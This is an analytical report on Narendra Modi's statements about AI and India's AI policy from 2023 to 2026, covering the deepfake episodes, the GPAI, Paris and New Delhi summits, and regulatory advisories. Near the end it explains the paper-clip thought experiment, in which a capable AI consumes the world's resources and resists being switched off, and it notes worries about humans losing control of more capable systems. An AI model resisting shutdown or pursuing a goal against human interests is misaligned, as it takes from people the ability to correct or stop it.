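# Narendra Modi on AI, 2023–2026: from deepfake warnings to the AI Impact Summit

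## Modi's warnings and his call for global rules in 2023

Narendra Modi, of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), has been Prime Minister of India since 2014. In late 2023 he warned that artificial intelligence could help destroy the 21st century and asked other governments to agree on global rules for it. By February 2026, when he hosted a world summit on AI in New Delhi, he spoke of the technology mainly as an opportunity. This seems to be only partly a turn from alarm to optimism, because Modi was already promoting AI in his 2023 speeches, sometimes at greater length than he warned about it.

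Modi made most of these statements at meetings of the G20 and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The G20 is a forum of major economies whose presidency passes to a new member each year. India held the presidency from December 2022 to November 2023, and Modi chaired the leaders' summit in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September 2023. Nine invited countries and 14 international organisations also took part, according to the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *G20 Summit* (2023). GPAI is an intergovernmental body that supports applied research on AI. It had 29 members in 2023, according to Modi's website, narendramodi.in. India was a founding member in 2020, hosted the GPAI summit in December 2023 and became lead chair for 2024.

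A separate series of AI summits began that autumn at Bletchley Park in Britain and continued in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Much of the discussion at all these meetings was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which in 2023 came mostly from American companies. Modi more often worried about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

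On 5 April 2023, Modi's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". According to a news agency report in Business Standard, *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth*, he also acknowledged risks including biased decisions, violations of privacy and uncertainty over who is responsible for harm. His remedies were best practice and a series of papers on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

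Two months later his junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the government would regulate AI after all, "through the prism of user harm", under a planned Digital India Act. EastMojo's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) describes this as a U-turn. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, attribute such changes to disagreement inside the government. They interviewed officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and found that the IT ministry favoured a light touch while other factions wanted more regulation. One advocate of "proactive regulatory intervention" sat on Modi's Economic Advisory Council. So when Modi began to ask for global rules, his ministers had not settled what they wanted for India.

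### The G20 summit, 10 September

On the second day of the G20 summit, Modi told the other leaders that new technologies were arriving with unprecedented scale and speed, citing AI as an example. The G20 had adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019. "We need to take one step further," he said, and made a mild first proposal for "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance". He promised that India would make suggestions but did not say what the framework would contain. He hoped all countries would benefit in economic development, the workforce and research. The official text, *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*, published on the Prime Minister's Office website, PMINDIA, does not mention deepfakes.

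Modi was firmer on cryptocurrency in the same speech. He asked for global regulatory standards, cited the Basel rules for banks as a model, and wanted concrete steps as soon as possible. He proposed no model or timetable for regulating AI, and he did not describe it as an urgent danger.

He also praised the G20's agreement on digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and data that India has built and offers to others. He later carried this theme over to AI, too.

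Other politicians at the summit were at least as ambitious. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, suggested an oversight body similar to the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023) reports that the leaders' communiqué included promises on rights, transparency and privacy, along with a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". Modi's proposal was consistent with the communiqué.

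### The garba video, 17 November

Modi's tone changed after a scandal in early November, when a video went viral in India in which someone had put the actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on the body of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer. Similar fakes of other film stars followed, and the IT ministry reminded the platforms of their duty to take such material down. On 17 November Modi raised the subject himself at a Diwali gathering for journalists at BJP headquarters in New Delhi.

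Modi said he had recently seen a deepfake of himself dancing garba, a Gujarati folk dance. He said he had admired how well it was made, given that he had not danced garba since his school days. He then warned that deepfakes could lead society into "a big crisis" and make "the fire of discontent" spread very quickly, according to Scroll.in's *PM Modi says deepfakes are a matter of serious concern*.

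Modi said deepfakes were dangerous because a large part of India's population has no "parallel verification system", a phrase quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Modi says deepfakes can trigger big crisis*. According to The Pioneer's *PM sounds alarm on deepfake*, he argued that people in villages and small towns tend to trust whatever looks like media, much as they respect anyone who wears saffron, the colour of Hindu holy men. He also said that because India is diverse, a false video can set one group against another. He compared the problem to cinema, where a film with a few contentious lines used to come and go, but now a group that feels insulted can make it hard to show the film at all. In these remarks he feared riots and a credulous public, and did not raise the worry, common among researchers at the time, that machines would escape human control.

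Modi proposed that journalists teach the public about deepfakes and that the companies label them. Aditi Tandon, reporting for The Tribune, quotes him as saying that he had told the ChatGPT team to mark deepfake videos the way tobacco packets carry a health warning. According to Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023), he made the request to Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and Altman agreed that the technology could do harm. OpenAI was an odd company to ask, because ChatGPT at that time produced text and still images, and the fakes then alarming India were face-swapped videos that people had made with other tools. People who make deepfakes to deceive also have good reason to remove the labels.

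The garba video showed a Modi lookalike and was not a deepfake, as the fact-checking site BOOM had established eight days before Modi spoke. Gandhi (2023), in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, traced the 30-second clip to a Diwali event at Harrow Leisure Centre in Britain on 4 and 5 November. The dancer was Vikas Mahante, a businessman and actor who makes appearances as Modi's double. The background and clothes matched a video on Mahante's Instagram page, an invitation to the event carried his photograph, and he told BOOM that "the person in the viral video is me". Alt News' fact-check, *No, man performing garba in viral video is not PM Narendra Modi*, reached the same conclusion. Odisha Bytes' *PM’s Doppelganger Clarifies Viral Garba Video Was Not Deepfake, ‘It Was Him’* quotes a public statement in which Mahante repeated the point after Modi's remarks. The account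 of the gathering on Modi's website, *Prime Minister Narendra Modi addresses Diwali Milan programme at BJP HQ*, still includes the anecdote without a correction.

The mistake weakens Modi's case for labels, since no AI tool had made the clip and no label would have been on it. People exposed the mistake by looking up the event. But Modi, with a large staff, had misjudged a video of himself more than a week after the answer was public, which gives some support to his claim that villagers will struggle to do better. The Mandanna video, which had started the discussion, was indeed a deepfake.

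### The virtual G20, 22 November

Five days later Modi raised the subject with the G20 leaders at an online meeting he had called before India's presidency ended. Most of his opening remarks concerned the war between Israel and Hamas, development aid and the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries for which the Indian government says it speaks). He spent only a few sentences on AI, calling deepfakes dangerous "for society, for the individual" and saying of AI that "we should work together on global regulation". "Regulation" was a stronger word than "framework", the term he had used in September when he spoke of AI governance. His IT minister had ruled out regulation for India in April.

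The English wording of Modi's remarks may not be exact. The Embassy of India, Cairo's copy of *Prime Minister’s Opening remarks at the Virtual G20 Leaders’ Summit* (2023) has a disclaimer calling it an "approximate translation", and Modi spoke in Hindi. In that copy he recalls his promise to make the G20 "ambitious", but the PMINDIA copy has "ambiguous". One line is more reliable than the rest because the Prime Minister's Office posted it that day in the mixture of languages he apparently used. It starts in Hindi and switches to English for the wish that AI "should reach the people, and it must be safe for the society". He mentioned access before safety and gave no sign of seeing a conflict between them.

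### The GPAI speech, 12 December

Modi made his fullest statement of the year three weeks later, when he opened the GPAI summit in New Delhi. Before the summit, three members of parliament had asked the government whether it was planning any policy on AI and on global rules for it. Chandrasekhar answered on 6 December, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023). He called AI the greatest invention of recent times and pointed to India's new data protection act and its existing internet rules. On international policy, he mentioned only India's leading role in GPAI. Two days later, as narendramodi.in's *PM writes a LinkedIn post on upcoming GPAI Summit* (2023) shows, Modi advertised the summit on social media with a list of fields where AI "has a positive impact". In the LinkedIn post, according to Business Standard's *With AI, India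 looks to take giant leap to empower citizens*, he promised that the Global South would not be the last to benefit.

The speech, in the English text on PMINDIA, opens with a line about proceeding "with great caution", then moves straight to promotion. Modi called India the most prominent player in AI talent and ideas. He described a new chatbot that tells farmers the status of their applications and payments, and said AI would completely transform Indian health care. He said government policy followed the spirit of "AI for all". He announced that India would launch an AI mission to build computing power for start-ups and researchers and promote applications in farming, health and education. (The government launched it as the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024.) He also said industrial training institutes would take AI skills to smaller cities.

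Modi then said that unequal access to technology had made societies more unequal in the last century, and that the world should not repeat the mistake with AI. He argued that people would accept AI only if they trusted it. For that, he said, young people need to see retraining alongside automation, citizens need to know that their data is secure, and countries of the Global South need a part in developing the technology. He also asked for data and algorithms that are transparent and free of bias. On this view, rules and safeguards make wide adoption possible, so he could promote AI and warn about it in the same speech without contradicting himself.

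He turned to the dangers only after this. He said AI could be the most significant tool of development in the 21st century, but could also "play the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". He named deepfakes, threats to cyber security, data theft and terrorists getting hold of AI tools, and added that AI-equipped weapons would have a huge effect on global security if terrorist organisations obtained them. He gave deepfakes only one sentence, though he had talked about them more than any other danger that autumn. All the dangers he listed involve people misusing AI, and he did not explain how any of them would cause destruction on the scale he described.

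His request was more definite than in September:

- Governments should create a global framework for the ethical use of AI, comparable to the agreements and protocols that exist on other international issues.
- The framework should include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools".
- They should finish it "within a given time limit", without wasting a moment, because the task was important "to protect humanity".

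Modi remarked that the year had only a few days left, but he gave no date for the time limit and did not say who should draft the framework or what would happen to a country or company that ignored it. The most concrete element was the testing protocols, which would have applied mainly to the American companies building frontier models. He could therefore ask for them abroad without burdening Indian start-ups, though he did not make that argument himself.

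Modi raised two further ideas in the speech as questions, though they are often listed among his proposals. He asked the assembled experts whether software could add a watermark, a visible or hidden mark showing that AI made the content, so that users would know its limits. He also asked them how much testing a tool should go through before its release. He then asked officials of India's central and state governments whether they could set up an audit that sorts AI tools into red, yellow and green "based on their capabilities". This idea concerned Indian administration and was separate from the global framework. Sorting tools by capability is unusual. The best-known scheme, the European Union's AI Act, has four levels of risk that depend largely on what people use a system for. Modi did not say what a red rating would lead to.

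He finished by saying that AI could offer digital services in India's hundreds of languages, revive languages that nobody speaks any more, carry Sanskrit literature forward and perhaps restore missing volumes of Vedic mathematics.

Modi's discussion of the dangers and the global framework fills one long paragraph, roughly a fifth of the speech. His staff gave it similar weight. The highlights at the top of the official summary, narendramodi.in's *PM inaugurates annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit* (2023), start with India's "AI innovation spirit" and list the global framework seventh.

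Neither the PMINDIA text of the GPAI speech nor the September statement has a translation note, though the November remarks to the G20 do. Modi probably gave at least part of the GPAI speech in Hindi, since some of his own posts about it are in that language. The quotations from the Diwali gathering are reporters' versions, which is one reason they differ.

### What the GPAI ministers approved

On 13 December, the day after the speech, the ministers of the GPAI countries approved a declaration, which was the closest thing to a response to Modi's request at the summit.

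| Modi on 12 December | GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) |
|---|---|
| A global framework within a time limit | A promise to continue work "within our respective jurisdictions", and support for developing "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms"; no deadline |
| Protocols for testing and deploying high-risk or frontier tools | None, though the ministers recognised how fast advanced systems were improving |
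| Deepfakes | Concern about misinformation and disinformation; no mention of deepfakes |
| Terrorists with AI tools, threats to cyber security | Only general references to security |
| Watermarks, a colour-coded audit | No mention |
| Retraining and jobs | Unemployment among the risks; support for developing skills |
| Computing power, a role for the Global South | Support for India's plan to widen access to computing, datasets and algorithms |
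| AI in farming | A new thematic priority for GPAI |

The declaration included most of what Modi had promoted but left out most of what he had warned about. The omissions may not have been a rebuff, since officials usually negotiate such texts well before ministers meet and are unlikely to have considered his proposals overnight and rejected them. GPAI was also poorly suited to setting global rules, because it ran applied projects and could not bind its members. Still, India was the host and incoming lead chair, so its officials were well placed to press for a deadline or a line on frontier testing if they wanted one. Either they did not press or other governments refused.

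Chandrasekhar presented the result to the press as a step forward for inclusion. The news report *GPAI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration* went further, reporting that the members had pledged to create a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI. That was close to what Modi had asked for, but much more than the ministers had signed. They had committed to national measures and to cooperation on projects, and had reaffirmed GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Within a year, GPAI's members had agreed to combine it with the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, in an integrated partnership that kept the GPAI name (Belgrade declaration of GPAI, 2024).

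## From India's 2024 AI advisory to Modi's Paris speech of February 2025

Modi kept warning about deepfakes after the GPAI summit. On 20 December 2023 he said that new technology could be very useful if used carefully, but that misuse could "create huge problems" (Krishnan, 2023, *Can India tackle deepfakes?*). Over the next three months, his government's IT ministry sent internet platforms three advisories, one of which it withdrew after two weeks.

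### Three advisories in three months

In November 2023 Vaishnaw announced that he would draw up regulations on deepfakes. He had published no draft by 26 December, when the ministry sent platforms an advisory instead. The ministry did not release the full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*, but Chandrasekhar later listed the main points for the upper house of parliament in the Rajya Sabha's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). Platforms had to remind users of prohibited content at every login, remove misinformation and impersonations, including deepfakes, and make it easy for victims to report them. A platform that failed to comply would lose its legal immunity for what its users posted.

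Most of this was already law. The IT Rules of 2021 gave platforms 36 hours to remove prohibited material after an official order or a complaint from the person impersonated, and 24 hours for sexual or morphed images. Pranesh Prakash, a policy consultant whom Krishnan interviewed, pointed out that fraud and impersonation were also illegal. He asked the government to say what gap it wanted to fill. Chandrasekhar did not identify such a gap in his answer to parliament.

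The ministry went much further after a dispute about Modi himself. In February 2024 a user on X showed that Google's chatbot Gemini, when asked whether Modi was a fascist, had answered that some experts described his policies as fascist. It had reportedly given no clear answer about Donald Trump or Xi Jinping. Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaking the IT Rules and the criminal code, and Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on politics and current events. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* suggests that the dispute may have prompted the next advisory, and the ministry's use of the word "unreliable" fits that account.

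On 1 March, MeitY told platforms in *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label the models' output as fallible. Although Modi had called in December for global protocols on testing and deploying powerful models, his ministry did not define "unreliable", explain how to apply for permission, or say what a model had to do to get it. Every chatbot then on the market made mistakes, so the clause, read literally, could cover all of them.

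The advisory also took up the watermark idea that Modi had raised at GPAI. The ministry wanted platforms whose tools could produce deepfakes or other misinformation to put a permanent label or hidden identifier in the output. The identifier was meant to help trace both the software and the person who made the fake, which would have made fraud and anonymous satire riskier.

IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding in India. But the ministry reminded companies that they could face prosecution under the underlying law and gave them 15 days to report what they had done. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the legal site IPRMENTLAW. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement. The newspaper Udayavani reported that the replacement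 kept the clause on synthetic media.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. The ministry acted quickly, but it was correcting its own mistake.

### The IndiaAI Mission

While the permission clause was still in force, Modi chaired the cabinet meeting that approved the AI programme he had promised at GPAI. The IndiaAI Mission received 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the time), which the government's PIB says is to last five years. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* lists seven components:

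- at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, built up with private partners;
- a centre to develop Indian foundation models;
- a platform for non-personal datasets;
- applications for problems that ministries and states put forward;
- university courses, and laboratories in smaller cities;
- finance for start-ups;
- "Safe & Trusted AI", which covers Indian safety tools, guidelines and "self-assessment checklists for innovators".

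By 7 March, the government had told developers to get official permission and had also offered them a checklist. It later kept the checklist approach. In a post on 7 March, Modi called the approval a step towards India becoming "a global leader in AI innovation" and did not mention safety. By late 2025 the programme had 38,000 GPUs, according to PIB, nearly four times the first target. The largest American companies were putting more than that into single data centres.

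### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

On 29 March, three weeks before voting began, Modi broadcast a conversation with Bill Gates. He told Gates that someone could misuse his voice and cause "widespread chaos" before people realised, and that AI-generated content should carry clear watermarks and a note of its source. "We need to establish some dos and don'ts," he said, as quoted in Tandon's *Watermarking AI-generated visuals, deepfakes a must*. He also complained about people who use AI out of laziness, for instance to draft a letter. The official summary, narendramodi.in's *PM Modi’s Candid Conversation with Bill Gates* (2024), mentions the remark about laziness but not deepfakes or watermarks.

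A month later, at a rally in Maharashtra on 29 April, Modi accused his opponents of using AI to distort the words of BJP leaders and make fake videos "in my voice", and he asked voters to tell the police, NDTV reported. India TV (2024) connects the speech to a video in which Amit Shah, the home minister, appeared to promise an end to quotas for lower castes and tribes. Someone had doctored an old clip of Shah promising to scrap a quota for Muslims in the state of Telangana.

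BOOM, the fact-checking site that had traced the garba video, classed the Shah clip as ordinary doctoring, not AI. If Modi had that clip in mind, he had again blamed AI for a video that was probably made without it. He was right that AI fakes of him existed, and BOOM found some of those too.

They were a small part of the problem. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, went through BOOM's 258 election fact-checks from March to May:

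| What BOOM found | Fact-checks |
|---|---|
| Old or unrelated pictures and videos passed off as recent election material | 111 |
| Cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated pictures and videos | 53 |
| AI-generated claims | 12 (9 voice clones, 3 video deepfakes) |

Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a detection tool, told BOOM that he had expected 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes but had processed only 800 to 1,000. He thought convincing fakes in Hindi and other Indian languages still cost too much to make. A WhatsApp helpline set up to catch AI fakes also received mostly simple edits, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

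These counts are limited because fact-checkers choose what to examine and don't see most of what circulates in private WhatsApp groups. But interviews suggest the same pattern. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India just after the vote, including political consultants and influencers who made AI content. Few had seen deceptive deepfakes. Those who made the content mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious for fear of legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The Reuters Institute found that parties used AI for speeches in several languages, personalised messages and videos of dead leaders.

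Some fakes deceived people or provoked complaints. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes synthetic videos in which two film actors seemed to endorse a party. On 6 May, more than two weeks after voting began, the Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, but this instruction also had no statutory force.

Modi had argued in 2023 that a fake video could set one community against another, but in the 2024 election politicians could do that without AI. BOOM found at least three cases in which Modi himself spread false information, including a misleading account of the opposition's manifesto. Jacob says all of them had "communal undertones".

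### Modi's 2024 speeches abroad and at home

After his re-election, Modi flew to Italy for the G7 summit. In *PM Modi's remarks at the G7 Summit Outreach Session in Italy* (2024), he credited technology with making the election "fair and transparent" and did not mention the fakes he had complained about six weeks earlier. He wanted to break up monopolies in technology and make technology "creative, not destructive". He presented the new AI mission as "A.I. for All" and promised to keep working with other countries to make AI transparent, fair and secure.

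In October 2024, Modi again raised the subject of global rules at an international assembly on telecommunications standards in New Delhi. He asked for worldwide "Do's and Don'ts" for digital technology and compared them to the rules that govern aviation, according to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 in New Delhi* (2024). Aviation regulators investigate crashes and certify aircraft before passengers fly on them, but Modi did not propose either step for AI. He asked the delegates for standards on ethical AI and data privacy that respect the diversity of nations.

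### The Paris address

On 11 February 2025 Modi opened the AI Action Summit in Paris, which he co-chaired with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. PMIndia's text of his address is only about 750 words long.

He began by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but the same app, asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He concluded that AI's potential was "absolutely amazing" but that people needed to think carefully about its biases, and he later called for datasets "free from biases". His example also shows that better data may not be enough. Most people are right-handed, so a representative collection of pictures would still show mostly right-handed writers. The developer also has to make the model follow an unusual instruction.

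Modi then said that AI was developing at unprecedented speed and that countries depended on one another, so they needed "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust. Governance, he added, was "also about promoting innovation" and about access for the Global South, which lacks computing power, talent, data and money. This broad definition lets him ask for safety rules, industrial policy and development aid under one name, but it gives governments little help when those aims conflict, for instance when a safety test would delay a useful product.

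Modi recommended open-source systems, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt, as a way to increase trust and transparency. They would also help countries that cannot afford to build models from scratch. But he did not mention that anyone who can adapt a model can often remove its watermarking, the remedy he had recommended to Gates.

Modi was reassuring about jobs and asked for retraining. He was more specific about energy, calling for green power and for models that need less data and fewer resources. He said the human brain composes poetry and designs spaceships on less power than most light bulbs. The brain uses about 20 watts, less than an old filament bulb but more than many LEDs. Efficient models would especially suit India, which had far fewer chips than the United States.

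As evidence that India could deliver, Modi cited its digital public infrastructure, which he said served more than 1.4 billion people "at a very low cost". He called this approach the foundation of the national AI mission and offered to share India's experience. The record supports the claim that India can deploy technology widely, because few states have put identity and payment systems into use on such a scale. It is weaker evidence that India can build leading models or make them safe. Payment systems follow fixed rules, and a failed transfer is easier to detect than a plausible but wrong answer from a language model.

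At the end of the Paris speech, Modi took up a worry he had not raised in his 2023 speeches. He said some people fear that machines will become more intelligent than humans, but "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans, and a sense of responsibility should guide them. This is a reasonable statement about who is to blame if things go wrong. It does not answer the worry that people might lose the ability to correct or stop systems more capable than themselves, because someone can be responsible for a machine and still fail to control it. If Modi meant that humans still had time to choose well, he had more reason to repeat his 2023 request for testing, but he did not.

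In Paris Modi left out the talk of destruction, the time limit and the frontier testing protocols of his GPAI speech fourteen months earlier. He mentioned deepfakes once, at the end of a list after cyber security and disinformation. The speech was short, which explains some of this, and as co-chair he had reasons to sound hopeful. The election may have made deepfakes seem less urgent, though Modi did not say so, but it cannot explain why he dropped frontier testing. A likelier reason is that his government was now paying for Indian models and had just learned how badly start-ups reacted to a demand that they seek permission.

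### The Paris statement and the offer to host

In his brief closing remarks (*PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, 2025), Modi welcomed a new AI foundation and a council for sustainable AI, asked for GPAI to include more of the Global South, and said India "would be happy to host the next Summit". The official account on PMIndia already presents India's hosting of the next summit as settled.

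That account also reports that the summit adopted a leaders' statement, but leaves out who refused to sign. India, France, China and dozens of other countries endorsed the text, a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Modi had found "unity in vision and unity in purpose" in the day's discussions. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had rejected even a non-binding declaration, so the kind of binding framework he had seemed to want in 2023 looked unlikely.

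### The podcast interview

In March 2025 Lex Fridman, an American podcaster and AI researcher, asked Modi how India could catch up with the United States. Modi answered that whatever the world does with AI "will remain incomplete without India", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Narendra Modi*. He called AI a collaboration that nobody could manage alone, and said India's greatest asset was its young engineers. He said an American executive had told him that a job advertisement for engineers would draw enough people to fill a room in the United States, but more than a football field could hold in India. The story is evidence of how many engineers India has more than of their expertise in building frontier models, and many of the best Indian researchers work abroad. Fridman named several Indian-born heads of American technology companies, and Modi took them as proof of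 what an Indian upbringing can do.

Fridman then asked Modi whether he worried that AI would replace humans. Modi replied that people had often seen technology as a threat to human existence, but that each time "humans adapted and stayed a step ahead". He added that no technology could replace human imagination, and asked whether AI was capable of caring for anyone. His argument depends on AI resembling earlier inventions, but in Paris a month earlier he had called it "very different from other technology milestones in human history".

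## The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026

Modi made his most detailed request for global rules since 2023 at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025. He asked for a "global compact on AI" with human oversight, transparency and safety by design, meaning safeguards built into a system from the start. According to the text on PMIndia, he also asked for "strict prohibitions" on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He wanted systems that affect human life, security or public trust to be auditable, and said humans must always keep ultimate responsibility for decisions.

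He did not repeat his 2023 requests for a time limit and for protocols on testing frontier models. The prohibitions were new, and severe if he meant them literally. But he had asked for labels on deepfakes before, and did so again three months after the summit, which makes sense only if some deepfakes stay legal. A complete ban would also cover the videos of dead leaders that Indian parties had used in the 2024 election, so he probably meant only deceptive deepfakes.

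Modi began the Johannesburg speech with a different complaint, that technology and its benefits were ending up "in a few hands". He wanted technology to be open-source and "human-centric" instead of exclusive and "finance-centric". This complaint influenced the New Delhi summit more than the compact did.

### Why India chose "impact"

Britain had called the first meeting in the series the AI Safety Summit, and France had called its own the AI Action Summit. India, which had offered in Paris to host the next one, named it the AI Impact Summit. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, explained the choice on 8 December 2025 at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). He said they had chosen the name because Modi had repeatedly told officials not to look at AI with fear. "We have tried to move away from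 the emphasis on safety," he added, towards what AI can do for human development.

Krishnan's interviewer cited a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI. Krishnan gave two reasons for the difference. Earlier machines replaced manual labour, but AI threatens office work, which employs a smaller share of people in India than in rich countries. Indians also see AI as a chance to "leapfrog" stages of development, for instance by giving diagnostic tools to a health service with too few doctors.

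The organisers' published reasons were more diplomatic. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* promises a move from "high-level political statements" to measurable results, and describes a widening gap between countries with AI resources and those without. The organisers set up seven working groups, which they called chakras, including one on "Safe and Trusted AI".

Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission and a lead organiser, said the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". But he thought the discussion had moved on since Bletchley Park, because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true" (Transformer, *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, 2026). This is weak evidence about the safety of stronger models, because those two years involved weaker ones and the worries at Bletchley were mostly about models that nobody had built yet. According to Transformer, Anthropic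 and OpenAI had warned only the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

### The inaugural address

Modi gave the inaugural address on 19 February 2026. In the text on PMIndia, he ranks AI with fire, writing and wireless communication as a turning point in history. He also compares it to nuclear power, which has shown both "destructive force" and "positive contributions". He says AI will likewise cause disruption if it is "directionless" and solve problems if people guide it well.

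Despite the nuclear comparison, Modi proposed no AI equivalent of the inspections, export controls and treaty on who may have weapons that governments use to limit nuclear dangers. India has never signed that treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets the early nuclear powers keep their weapons. The same objection would apply to an AI regime that reserved the strongest models for countries that already have them.

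Modi said people should give AI "the open sky" but "keep the command in our own hands". His example was GPS, which suggests a route while the driver decides where to go. The comparison fits chatbots fairly well but AI agents less well, because companies sell agents to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

He then presented his principles for AI under the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for "human":

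- **Moral and Ethical Systems:** developers should build AI on ethical guidelines.
- **Accountable Governance:** there should be transparent rules and "robust oversight".
- **National Sovereignty:** data belongs to those who generate it.
- **Accessible and Inclusive:** AI should be a "multiplier" and not a monopoly.
- **Valid and Legitimate:** AI should be lawful and verifiable.

Modi gave each principle about a sentence and did not say who should apply them. Few governments would object to any of them, except perhaps the third, which seems to combine two different ideas. If data belongs to those who generate it, patients own their medical records, but under national sovereignty the state can decide where those records may go.

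Modi was more combative about openness. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret, whereas India believes AI will benefit the world only when it is shared. He asked the audience to develop AI as a "Global Common Good" and argued that with open code "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". That argument fits ordinary software, where reviewers can find faults by reading the code, better than it fits language models, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody can check by reading. Openness still helps make models safer, because outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but it also helps the terrorists he had warned about in 2023.

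Modi's government also treated AI as a strategic asset. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure chip supplies and counter China's AI efforts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

Modi called global standards an "urgent need" because deepfakes and fabricated content were "destabilizing open societies". He wanted authenticity labels on digital content, like the nutrition labels on food, along with watermarks and clear standards on sources. In 2023 he had compared such labels to the health warnings on tobacco. The food comparison better suits a government that wants people to use AI, because a nutrition label lists what is in a product without calling it harmful. But food labels work because inspectors can find the manufacturer, and the maker of a deceptive video is usually hard to find.

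Modi spoke briefly about children. He said AI should be "child-safe and family-guided", comparing this to the care schools take in choosing what goes into a syllabus. He proposed no age limit, test or duty for companies.

Near the end, Modi divided the world into people who see fear in AI, "and speak only of that fear", and people who see fortune in it. He said, "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI." The division leaves out most people who work on AI safety, many of whom build AI and expect great benefits from it. It also leaves out Modi himself, who had warned about deepfakes a minute or two earlier. It is a poor description of opinion, but it was useful to a host who wanted investors to see India as welcoming.

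Modi gave several reasons for this confidence. India has the world's largest youth population and, he said, its biggest pool of technical talent. He also cited its "energy and capacity", its "policy clarity", and the three Indian companies that had launched AI models at the summit. He argued that because India is so diverse, a model that succeeds there "can be deployed globally". These are reasons to expect India to benefit from AI, but they have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

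The claim of policy clarity is also doubtful. Four days earlier, the government's Press Information Bureau had published an explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which acknowledges "insufficient clarity" about whether developers, deployers or users are liable when AI does harm. Modi may have meant only that the government had clearly decided to encourage AI.

### Glass boxes and paper clips

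Modi spoke again the same day at the leaders' plenary. The official account, PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is a summary, so most of the wording comes from his officials. He told the leaders that AI had made the scope for unethical behaviour "unlimited" and that companies should care about purpose as well as profit. He then made three suggestions.

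Modi's first proposal was a trusted global framework for the data that companies use in training, since bad data produces bad results. The second was a "glass box" in place of a "black box". Researchers usually call a model a black box because they cannot explain how it reaches its answers. Modi asked for something easier, which was for companies to make their safety rules visible and verifiable. Several frontier developers already published such rules, as they had promised at the Seoul summit. Verification would be the bigger change, because someone outside the company would need the right to check whether it follows its own rules, and Modi did not say who that should be.

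His third suggestion was that clear human values should guide AI, and he cited the "paper clip problem". In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, a very capable machine has the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine has no malice, but it has no reason to stop, so it turns more and more of the world's resources, including those people need to live, into paper clips. It also resists attempts to switch it off, because it could then no longer make paper clips. The danger comes from combining great ability with a goal that leaves out most of what people care about.

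Modi told the leaders that such a machine could use up all the world's resources, and concluded that humans must always decide the direction of technology. His 2023 warnings had been about people misusing AI, but this was a standard example of how a machine could do enormous harm without anyone intending it. He said on the same day that India saw no fear in AI.

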